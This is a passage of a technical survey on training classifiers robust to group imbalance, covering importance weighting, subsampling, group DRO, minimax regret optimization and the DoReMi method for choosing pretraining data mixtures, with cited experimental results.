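All this concerns single updates, and over long training the weights may hardly affect the final model. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

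The final networks also made similar predictions. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% agreement between networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement across weightings, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some random disagreement.

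The usual explanation starts from the margin m, the amount by which the model's output favors the correct class. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, an example with a large margin has a loss of about e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w, which is about 4.1 for the 62-to-1 ratio in Waterbirds. This shift matters a lot when typical margins are around 2 but very little when they are around 100. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger, so the margins keep growing and the fixed shift matters less. For linear classifiers, earlier proofs showed that the decision boundary approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Weighting doesn't move the examples, so this limiting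 boundary is the same for all positive weights.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers probably stop training many models while the weights still matter. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, since it keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and doesn't limit the margins, didn't preserve the effect.

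When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class's training data, the trained networks assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. Their simplest proof concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Whatever the weights are, each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one point that such updates can reach from the starting parameters fits every example exactly, so ERM, upweighting and group DRO all give the same model if they reach zero training loss.

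They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. All three methods converged to the same parameters, with or without a weak penalty on parameter size. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the methods gave different models, but the training loss no longer reached zero. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss. If regularization still lets the training loss fall below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

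The proofs for unregularized training require every example's weight to converge to a positive value. Group DRO gives zero weight to any group whose risk stays below the maximum, but it can still meet this condition because all the groups' risks approach zero together in unregularized training. Subsampling doesn't meet it because discarded examples have zero weight. The model doesn't have to fit them, so it can reach a different solution.

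A low weight on the original distribution may therefore do no harm in a network that fits all its training data, because such a network is close to the ERM model and keeps ERM's average accuracy. It also keeps ERM's errors on rare groups. Zhai and colleagues' results assume very long training and, for neural networks, extreme width, so they describe a limit that a real network may not reach.

### Whether the loss function is responsible

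Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem is the exponential shape of cross-entropy, and not the size of the network. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, roughly as 1/m^α. Multiplying this loss by w gives

w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α

The weight now divides the margin by a constant instead of subtracting a constant from it. This effect doesn't fade as margins grow, so the final classifier still depends on the weights.

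The usual weights are too small for this loss. For α = 1, Wang and colleagues studied a linear classifier with far more dimensions than examples and τ times as many examples in one class as in the other. They proved that a weight of about τ³ on the small class gives a low error, whereas the usual choice would be τ. If one class is ten times as large as the other, the weight should be around 1,000 instead of 10. The weight must be this large because a heavily weighted example quickly gains a large margin, which shrinks its gradient. A weight of w therefore increases the example's influence only by a factor of w^(1/3). In the same setting, cross-entropy leads to the widest-gap classifier, which has an error of at least 12.5% when the imbalance is severe.

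They then trained ResNet-50 networks to tell blond from dark hair on 2% of CelebA, in which the smallest group, blond men, had 33 images. All the networks in the table trained until they fitted every training image, without early stopping or strong regularization.

| Training on 2% of CelebA | Average over a group-balanced test set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 43.1% |
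| Cross-entropy, upweighted | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| New loss, upweighted | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy, group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| New loss, group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy, subsampled | 82.3% | 72.1% |

Upweighting had no effect with cross-entropy but helped with the new loss, as the theory predicts. Subsampling had the highest worst-group accuracy, even though it left only 132 training images. That result is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points, compared with 1.9 for group DRO with the new loss. The average weights each group equally, so none of these figures measures accuracy on the original distribution.

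Early stopping helped about as much as changing the loss. With cross-entropy and ordinary weights, it raised the average from 79.3% to 84.9%. With early stopping and squared weights, the new loss reached 85.9% and cross-entropy reached 85.1%, a difference within the noise. On a cat-and-dog task with ten times as many cats as dogs, the new loss kept a small but statistically significant lead under early stopping (63.5% versus 61.2% with the larger weights).

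Zhai and colleagues accept that the new loss makes the weights matter and list it among promising directions, but their proofs for squared loss show that an exponential shape is not the only reason weights can fail to matter. Squared loss has an exact target for each example, and when a model can fit every target, no errors remain for the weights to trade off.

### Discarding most of the data

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that subsampling works better than weighting for large networks, even though it discards data. The standard advice had been that weighting is at least as good. They trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA with upweighted groups. The narrowest could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.4%. As the networks became wider, average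 accuracy improved, but worst-group accuracy fell below 40%.

With subsampling, wider networks improved on both measures, even though it kept just 3.4% of the images.

| Training on CelebA | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, upweighted, all data | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Large network, subsampled | 88.9% | 84.9% |

CelebA's test set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set, so average accuracy here reflects performance on the original distribution. Discarding 96.6% of the images did not lower average accuracy relative to the small network. But the comparison doesn't include a large ERM network, which would be the natural baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost to subsampling. In 2019 experiments with the larger ResNet-50, Sagawa and colleagues reported 94.6% average accuracy for ERM with early stopping and 91.8% for group DRO, whose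 worst-group accuracy was 88.3%. Those figures suggest that subsampling lowers average accuracy on the original distribution by several percentage points, although some of the gap must come from the different networks.

Sagawa and colleagues explained the 2020 results by counting how many examples a network has to memorize. Suppose that shape suggests the wrong bird for 15% of Waterbirds images, as in the earlier invented example. A network that relies on the background then has to memorize the 240 training images where the background is misleading, while one that relies on shape has to memorize about 719. If training tends to find the solution that requires less memorization, the network will rely on the background. Upweighting doesn't change either number. After subsampling, the background is misleading in 112 of the 224 remaining images and shape in about 34, so relying on shape requires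 less memorization.

They proved a version of this for linear classifiers, but under extreme conditions, with at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples in the majority groups. Simulations with a 90% majority showed the same pattern: the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error for very large models leveled off at around 55%. When the groups were equally large, increasing the model's size no longer hurt the worst group. Removing the misleading feature also eliminated the problem, which supports the explanation.

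### The methods compared after tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which negation words such as "never" often appear when the second sentence contradicts the first. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data, in percent.

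| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Upsampling classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Upsampling groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO has the highest average across the datasets, at 80.5%, compared with 78.8% for subsampling groups and 78.4% for upsampling them. The lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2%, and upsampling and group DRO both average 81.3%.

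Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Negation words appear in only about 7% of its examples, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and the benefit of removing the correlation may not make up for the lost data. Group DRO can adjust its weights only as far as the losses require. But the amount of data lost can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps 4.4% of MultiNLI and works well on CelebA, where it keeps an even smaller share. A model may need more examples to learn to judge sentence pairs than to recognize hair color.

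These results cover only worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how much balancing lowers accuracy on the original distribution. Sagawa and colleagues measured both for group DRO on MultiNLI in 2019. With early stopping, average accuracy was 82.8% for ERM and 81.4% for group DRO, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 77.7%. The 1.4-point loss on the original distribution seems small relative to the 11.7-point gain for the worst group.

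Tuning mattered more than balancing on Waterbirds. ERM reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy, 25.5 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for ERM with standard regularization. Group subsampling added only 3.6 points. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for group upsampling.

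When they limited the choice to models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group upsampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling, as the theory of fading weights would predict. The stopping points also fit the theory. On Waterbirds, the best upsampling runs stopped after about 3 epochs and the best subsampling runs after about 175. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images, 3 epochs of upsampling include each waterbird on land about 64 times but only about 64% of the landbirds on land. Upsampling with early stopping therefore also leaves out part of the original data.

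Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it takes less compute. A typical epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 33 for upsampling and 39 for group DRO. A developer who also cares about the original distribution would also need to check average accuracy.

### Long training, and a mixture of methods

LaBonte and colleagues trained models without such careful tuning. They balanced classes instead of groups, since developers often have no group labels, and used standard settings until the models nearly fitted the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed and ended up no better than without balancing. The two methods behaved much alike throughout, which is unsurprising because they are equal in expectation.

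They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the small class, which in CelebA is the 1,387 blond men. Balancing the classes samples each blond person 5.7 times as often as each person with other hair, so a long training run repeats these men many times. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, appears to prevent the collapse.

Subsampling the classes avoided the collapse on CelebA because it kept every blond man and raised their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the larger class and cutting them to the number of waterbirds reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The remaining dataset has roughly 1,057 birds of each kind on the matching background and 56 on the other, so the background still predicts the class 95% of the time.

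Their remedy combines subsampling with upsampling. The developer discards part of the larger class until it is, for example, two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upsamples the smaller class to balance the batches. At a ratio of 2:1, Waterbirds keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 when subsampling alone balances the classes. The program draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often when upsampling alone balances them.

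The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1% at 2:1, compared with 79.9% for upsampling) and on CivilComments (77.6% at 3:1). On CelebA, plain subsampling was still best (74.1%). Upsampling to a 2:1 ratio without discarding any data did worse than the mixture, which suggests that discarding some data itself helped. Each figure averages only three runs, so the 1.2-point lead on Waterbirds is weak evidence. This comparison, too, covers only worst-group accuracy.

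Choosing the method did not require group labels, because picking the one with the best accuracy on the worst *class* in the validation data led to the same choice on all three datasets. LaBonte and colleagues also found that, with a suitable balancing method, larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group. The harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues saw in 2020 therefore depends on the training method. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data is another way to limit overfitting to rare examples.

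### Choosing which groups to balance

Researchers have more recently examined whether developers are balancing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) begins with a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex did not close the gap. Researchers later found that the model was relying on chest drains and electrode wires, which were present in different proportions for men and women. Once they balanced the test data for those objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

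Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this structure, three of images and one of online comments, and trained 306 models using different methods and group definitions. Some definitions gave large improvements over ERM, but others gave substantially worse results than no correction.

The proportions in their design explain this. Suppose half the data are men and half are women, with both labels equally common within each sex. A misleading attribute agrees with the label for 95% of the men and 80% of the women. Upsampling by sex, or by sex and label, therefore changes nothing in expectation, and the attribute still agrees with the label 87.5% of the time. Upsampling by attribute and label reduces this to 50%, but some correlation remains within each sex, in opposite directions. Balancing all eight combinations of sex, attribute and label removes the correlation completely.

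Alloula and colleagues propose as a general rule that a set of groups is useful to the extent that some weighting of them can reproduce the unbiased test distribution. Yi, Lai and Li's 2026 experiments on synthetic data are a loose parallel, because accuracy depended on which images they left unperturbed as well as how many.

The rule also applies to group DRO. When the groups are defined by sex, group DRO can shift weight toward the women, for whom the attribute is less reliable. But even if it put all the weight on them, the attribute would still agree with the label 80% of the time, and the model would no longer learn from half of the original data.

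## Comparing each environment with the best loss attainable on it

Group DRO also goes wrong when some groups have noisier labels than others, for the same reason as with Słowik and Bottou's bad cameras. Suppose annotators on a two-class task labeled the original data perfectly but mislabeled a random 25% of the examples in a second environment. Nobody can predict which labels are wrong, so even the best possible model has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.56 on the noisy environment. Group DRO therefore gives the original distribution no weight at the solution as long as the model's loss there is below 0.56. A model could have that loss on the original data while giving the correct label a probability of only 57% on every image.

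With squared loss, the noise is a separate term, as Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, point out. If h₀(x) is the true average of y for inputs like x, the risk of a model h is

E[(h(x) − y)²] = E[(h(x) − h₀(x))²] + E[variance of y given x]

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it makes no difference when there is only one distribution. But it can differ a lot between distributions, and a worst-case objective compares their losses. Minimizing that objective may then select a model that does slightly better on the noisiest distribution over one that is closer to the truth overall.

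### Excess risk and minimax regret

The *excess risk* or *regret* on environment e is Rₑ(θ) − Rₑ*, where Rₑ* is the lowest risk that any model of the same kind can reach there. **Minimax regret optimization (MRO)** minimizes the largest excess risk:

minimize over θ: maxₑ [ Rₑ(θ) − Rₑ* ]

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed minimax regret as an alternative to worst-case risk. Minimax regret is a special case of the worst-case problem with allowances that Słowik and Bottou studied, in which each environment's allowance is its lowest attainable risk.

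The effect on the weights can be large. In the table, the four environments have the same risks as in the earlier invented example, and the attainable risks are also invented. The table compares the weights from using risks with those from using excess risks, in each case after 500 group DRO updates with γ = 0.01 and fixed risks.

| Environment | Risk | Lowest attainable | Excess risk | Weight from risk | Weight from excess risk |
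|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 28.6% |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 11.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth | 1.30 | 1.27 | 0.03 | 86.5% | 22.3% |

The original distribution now has the highest weight, because it has the most room for improvement. It gets no special treatment, though, so if its excess risk were below the maximum at the solution, its weight there would be zero, just as it is under group DRO when its risk is below the maximum. If some model keeps the excess risk below 0.1 in every environment, MRO guarantees that its solution's risk on the original is less than 0.1 above that of the best model for the original alone. Group DRO guarantees only that the risk on the original won't exceed the largest risk across environments.

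MRO doesn't remove misleading cues either. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses color has the lowest error in both training environments, so its regret is zero. A classifier that uses shape has regrets of 5 points in one environment and 15 in the other. MRO therefore selects the color classifier, as group DRO does. Because MRO limits the total loss on the original distribution, including the part that comes from requiring invariance, it can rule out an increase in loss that the developer was willing to accept for invariance.

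### The example where group DRO has seven times the regret

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the problem by estimating a mean under squared loss. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other is a coin flip that produces 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Only two estimates are allowed, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin flip | Regret, constant | Regret, coin flip |
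|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because the largest risk is 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.29 at 0.3. Compared with 0.3, this choice lowers the risk on the coin flip by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21. MRO chooses 0.3 because the largest regret is 0.03 at 0.3 and 0.21 at 0.6. Almost all of the risk on the coin flip is variance that no estimate can remove.

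The restriction to two estimates exaggerates the difference, but the problem remains without it. If any number is allowed, the group DRO estimate is 0.5, which is best for the coin flip, and the constant has zero weight because its risk there (0.16) is still below the coin flip's minimum of 0.25. MRO gives 0.3, where both regrets are 0.04 and each distribution has a weight of one half. Minimizing a plain average of the two risks also gives 0.3, so the benefit of MRO over ERM depends on the learning problem.

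Agarwal and Zhang also derive general bounds. For Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different variances, the bound on MRO's risk on each distribution is that distribution's own variance plus a sampling error, while the bound for group DRO is the largest variance plus the same error. When the variances are similar, these bounds give little reason to prefer MRO.

### Where group DRO arguably chooses better

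The same paper gives a counterexample with three models and two distributions, here called P and Q. The risks come from the paper, with its small constant ε set to 0.01.

| Model | Risk on P | Risk on Q | Regret on P | Regret on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

MRO chooses model B, whose largest regret is 0.50, over model C, whose largest regret is 0.51. Group DRO chooses C. Most people would probably also prefer C here, since its loss is 0.01 higher than B's on P but 0.5 lower on Q.

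MRO chooses badly because it measures regret on P against model A, which has far lower risk there than the other two models but is useless on Q. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, potentially because of overfitting. If A's true risk on P were 0.02, and the measured zero came from memorized examples, the regrets on P would be 0.48 for B and 0.49 for C. The largest regrets would then be 0.50 for B and 0.49 for C, so correcting an error of only 0.02 in the attainable risk would make MRO choose C.

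If the original distribution is instead like P, MRO's choice favors it, making the loss on P slightly lower but the loss on Q much higher. Whether that is a fault depends on how much more the developer cares about the original distribution than about Q.

### Estimating the attainable loss

Developers don't know Rₑ*, so they must estimate it. Agarwal and Zhang train a separate ERM model on each distribution and subtract its loss from the loss of the model being evaluated. Each round then fits a model to completion on the current weighted mixture and applies the group DRO update with the estimated excess risk in place of the risk. The analysis requires about n² rounds for n examples, so 1,000 examples would need about a million fits. The method is therefore practical only for models that take very little compute to train.

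Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the complete fits with small gradient steps. One version trains a model for each environment, measures its loss on fresh samples, and then runs the worst-case algorithm on the differences between the shared model's losses and these measured losses. Another trains all the models side by side, so it can return a solution at any time, but it has to maintain one additional model per environment.

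They also bound the harm from errors in the estimates. If each environment's reference model has a risk at most 0.05 above the lowest attainable, then for the unweighted objective, the bound on the gap between the final model's worst regret and the lowest possible worst regret grows by at most 0.10, twice the largest error. The bound is general, but the guarantee that training will find accurate estimates assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

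A reference model with too little training makes the attainable loss look too high, so the environment seems to have less room for improvement and gets too little weight. An overfitted reference model makes the attainable loss look too low if the developer measures it on the training data. A large network can memorize even wrong labels, which brings its training loss close to zero in every environment. Subtracting that loss would change almost nothing, so MRO would turn back into group DRO and again concentrate weight on the noisy environment. The developer therefore has to measure the reference models' loss on held-out data.

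Environments also differ in how much data they have. Zhang and colleagues multiply each excess risk by a factor that grows with the number of examples, because larger samples allow more accurate estimates. If the original distribution has a million examples and the smallest environment has 10,000, their formula weights the original's excess risk about nine times as heavily as the smallest environment's. This weighting has a purely statistical motivation, but it also protects the original distribution, which usually has the most data.

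Hastings and colleagues avoid the separate reference models altogether for squared loss. They train an adversary f to find predictable patterns in the model's errors:

minimize over h: max over environments and f of E[ 2(y − h(x)) · f(x) − f(x)² ]

For a given x, the best choice is f(x) = h₀(x) − h(x), which makes the expression equal to (h₀(x) − h(x))². Random noise in y averages out because f depends only on x. If the adversary is flexible enough, this objective has the same solution as minimax regret with squared loss. The reported performance on CelebA is comparable to MRO's, with a shorter running time.

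### A setting where worst-case risk is provably worse

The coin-flip example shows that the two objectives can differ, but not how much they can differ in a realistic class of problems. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, October 2026) answers this for linear regression with several outputs. The paper considers a model trained on one distribution and used on another. The two distributions differ by at most ε in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

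The comparison uses each method's worst regret over all problems with p inputs, m outputs and difficulty at most κ. Difficulty grows with the size of the true coefficients and with the noise relative to how much the inputs vary in their least variable direction.

| Method | Worst regret, up to constant factors, for κ ≥ 2 and p ≥ m |
|---|---|
| ERM | Unlimited |
| Worst-case risk (DRO) | √m · κε² |
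| Minimax regret | κε² |
| ERM with a penalty on the largest singular value | κε² |

No method can improve on the order κε², so with 100 outputs DRO's worst regret is roughly 10 times the best attainable, ignoring constants. The constructions behind this result spread independent noise over many outputs. The noise adds the same amount to every model's risk on the new data, so it cancels out of the regret. But it raises the worst-case risk that DRO is meant to control, which makes DRO's coefficient on one of the inputs too large.

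DRO matches minimax regret, up to constants, when the noise is concentrated in a few directions, as it always is with a single output. When ε is small enough, all four methods do about equally well. In simulations with p = m and between 20 and 400 total dimensions, DRO's regret grew roughly with the square root of the dimension, while the regret of MRO and the penalized method stayed roughly constant. When Nietert and Kuhn gave the methods an ε much larger than the true one, plain ERM did best.

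This theorem concerns every distribution near a single source, whereas group DRO works with a list of named groups. It also assumes a linear model, which is far simpler than a neural network. Still, it shows that ignoring attainable loss can substantially hurt performance even when the maximum size of the shift is known exactly. Penalizing the largest singular value achieves the same rate without estimating attainable loss.

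### DoReMi and the original mixture of a language dataset

Language-model pretraining is the largest practical test of the idea. Pretraining datasets combine sources such as web pages, books and computer code. Code has a much lower loss than web text because it is more predictable, and no amount of training will make the two losses equal. Minimizing worst-case risk would therefore put most of the weight on the least predictable source.

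In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used excess loss to choose what proportion of the training data comes from each source, or domain. They tested the method on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset with 22 domains. The original distribution is The Pile in its default proportions.

DoReMi starts by training a small *reference model* with 280 million parameters on the default proportions. It then trains a *proxy model* of the same size with group DRO. Each batch contains the domains in equal proportions, and the algorithm compares the two models' losses on every token (a word or piece of a word). The clipped excess loss of domain i is

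λᵢ = average over its tokens of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

The domain weights αᵢ start out equal. At each step, the algorithm applies the group DRO update to them, with λᵢ in place of the risk and γ = 1. It then mixes in a small equal share for each of the k domains:

αᵢ ← (1 − c) · αᵢ + c/k

This smoothing, with c = 0.001, keeps every domain weight above zero. The proxy then takes a training step on the domains' losses, multiplied by the new weights. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy and average the domain weights over all the steps. They then train a model with 8 billion parameters in the usual way on data sampled in those average proportions. Training the two small models takes 8% as much compute as training the large one.

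Unlike MRO, DoReMi uses a single reference model for all the domains. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simplified version for cases where training a separate model for each environment would take too much compute. The shared model's loss on a domain is what ordinary training on the original mixture achieves, not the lowest loss attainable, so DoReMi looks for proportions under which no domain falls far behind ordinary training. This comparison may be more useful to a developer who wants to protect the original distribution.

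The new proportions were very different from the original ones.

| Domain of The Pile | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the baseline on all 22 domains, including ArXiv, whose share had fallen by a factor of 29. Its average loss was 1.40, compared with 1.64 for the baseline. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, while the baseline took 200,000.

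The improvement on every domain means that the baseline was far from the best model for its own mixture, because a model of the same size with lower loss on every domain also has a lower average loss on the default proportions. The gain must therefore come from faster or more general learning. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that what the model learns from the domains in between helps it on all domains.

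In an ablation, using the excess loss (the proxy's loss minus the reference's) produced more accurate final models than using either term alone. The proxy's loss alone favors the hardest domains, while the reference's loss with its sign reversed favors the easiest.

### Later tests on other mixtures

In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) tested DoReMi on SlimPajama, which has seven domains, as a baseline for their own method. They trained the reference model on equal proportions of the domains. DoReMi gave CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages, 26.8% of the weight when the reference and proxy models had 60 million parameters, 38.1% when they had 82 million, and 37.8% when they had 124 million.

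The length of training affected the weights more than these differences in model size did. The weights after 10,000 and 50,000 steps differed by an average of 8 percentage points per domain, compared with 3.7 points between the 60- and 82-million-parameter versions and 0.9 between the 82- and 124-million ones. The table gives the perplexity of final models with 684 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

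| Domain of SlimPajama | Equal proportions | DoReMi, 10,000 steps | DoReMi, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 8.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Books | 45.0 | 50.6 | 42.6 |
| C4 (web pages) | 49.1 | 56.1 | 41.4 |
| CommonCrawl | 45.9 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| GitHub | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| StackExchange | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Average | 16.5 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

DoReMi did worse than equal proportions when the auxiliary training was short and slightly better when it was long. Even with long training, it raised perplexity on ArXiv, GitHub and StackExchange, so the new weights involved a trade-off here. The average loss fell by only about 0.02, a tenth of the improvement on The Pile, although the datasets, baselines and model sizes all differ.

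DoGE's own method reached an average perplexity of 15.8 after 10,000 steps. It increases a domain's weight when that domain's gradient points the same way as the sum of all the domains' gradients, so it favors data that help the model on other domains. Training on some sources helps a lot with others. When Fan and colleagues left GitHub out of training and used it as the target, DoGE gave 69% of the weight to StackExchange, which also contains a lot of code.

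In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing proportions against *stratified sampling*, which draws every source equally often. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of SlimPajama's sources. In one test, DoReMi's reference and proxy models each had a full-length training run, and in another they shared half a run's worth of steps. The last two columns give the change in average perplexity relative to stratified sampling.

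| Sources | Stratified sampling | DoReMi, full-length runs | DoReMi, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | +1.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

With full-length runs, DoReMi beat stratified sampling by small margins on three of the six combinations and did much worse on two, both of which mixed GitHub code with web text. Perplexity on web text is about ten times as high as on code, so web text dominates the average perplexity, and any mixture with too little of it scores badly. None of the existing methods beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, but Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, did, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points.

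Chen and colleagues explain the results with a simple rule for how the proportions pⱼ change the loss Lᵢ on each source during one stage of training:

next Lᵢ = current Lᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · pⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is how much training on source j helps with source i. With these numbers fitted to real training runs, the rule explained about 95% of the variation in the losses. In this framework, DoReMi's update corresponds to setting Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j differ, as if no source helped with any other. Among the online methods studied, those whose implied numbers were closer to the fitted ones tended to do better, although the relationship was only moderate.

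This criticism applies mainly to DoReMi as a way to lower the *average* loss. DoReMi aims to minimize the largest excess loss, and its update doesn't need to predict how sources help each other to do that. If training on StackExchange lowers the excess loss on GitHub, GitHub's weight falls too.

A much simpler rule, UniMax, divides the training budget as evenly as possible among the sources but limits how often any text may repeat. For example, with a budget of 100 billion tokens, a limit of four repetitions, and three sources of 500, 200 and 5 billion tokens, the smallest source can supply only 20 billion, so the other two supply 40 billion each. In January 2025, Held, Paranjape and colleagues reported in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* that heuristics based on token counts did better than both manually chosen and learned mixtures. UniMax is one such heuristic,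 since it needs only the size of each source and no reference model.

### Whether the idea or the estimate is at fault

DoReMi's objective can be used to check the weights it finds. A developer can always keep the reference mixture, and a model of the same size trained on it has an excess loss of about zero on every domain. Proportions that minimized the largest excess loss would do at least as well, so no domain would end up noticeably worse than under the reference mixture. On The Pile, none did for the 8-billion-parameter model. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, however, the final model's loss on ArXiv was 0.15 higher with the 50,000-step weights than with equal proportions, which were also the reference mixture. Chen and colleagues' average on GitHub and C4 rose by 5.3, so at least one of the two sources must have got worse. In both of these experiments DoReMi did not minimize the largest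 excess loss, so the fault lies in how it finds the weights rather than in the choice of excess loss.

Small proxy models are only part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues varied their size and found that bigger was not always better.

| Reference and proxy size | Average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model | Worst domain's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (default proportions) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 |
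| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The largest proxy also favored a different web source, OpenWebText. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DoReMi lost by a wide margin on two combinations even though its trial models were no smaller than the final ones. Shorter trial runs narrowed both margins but worsened the result on all seven sources. Using more compute for the estimates evidently doesn't guarantee better weights.

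Part of the trouble seems to come from how the proxy trains. The 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary baseline of the same size on all 22 domains, with an average of 2.02 compared with 1.87. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy multiplies losses by weights, whereas the final model samples the data in the new proportions. The effective sample size supports their explanation. A batch of 512 examples contains about 23 from each domain, and under DoReMi's final weights for The Pile, the batch is only as informative as about 60 equally weighted examples. The proxy's training is therefore much noisier than the final model's.

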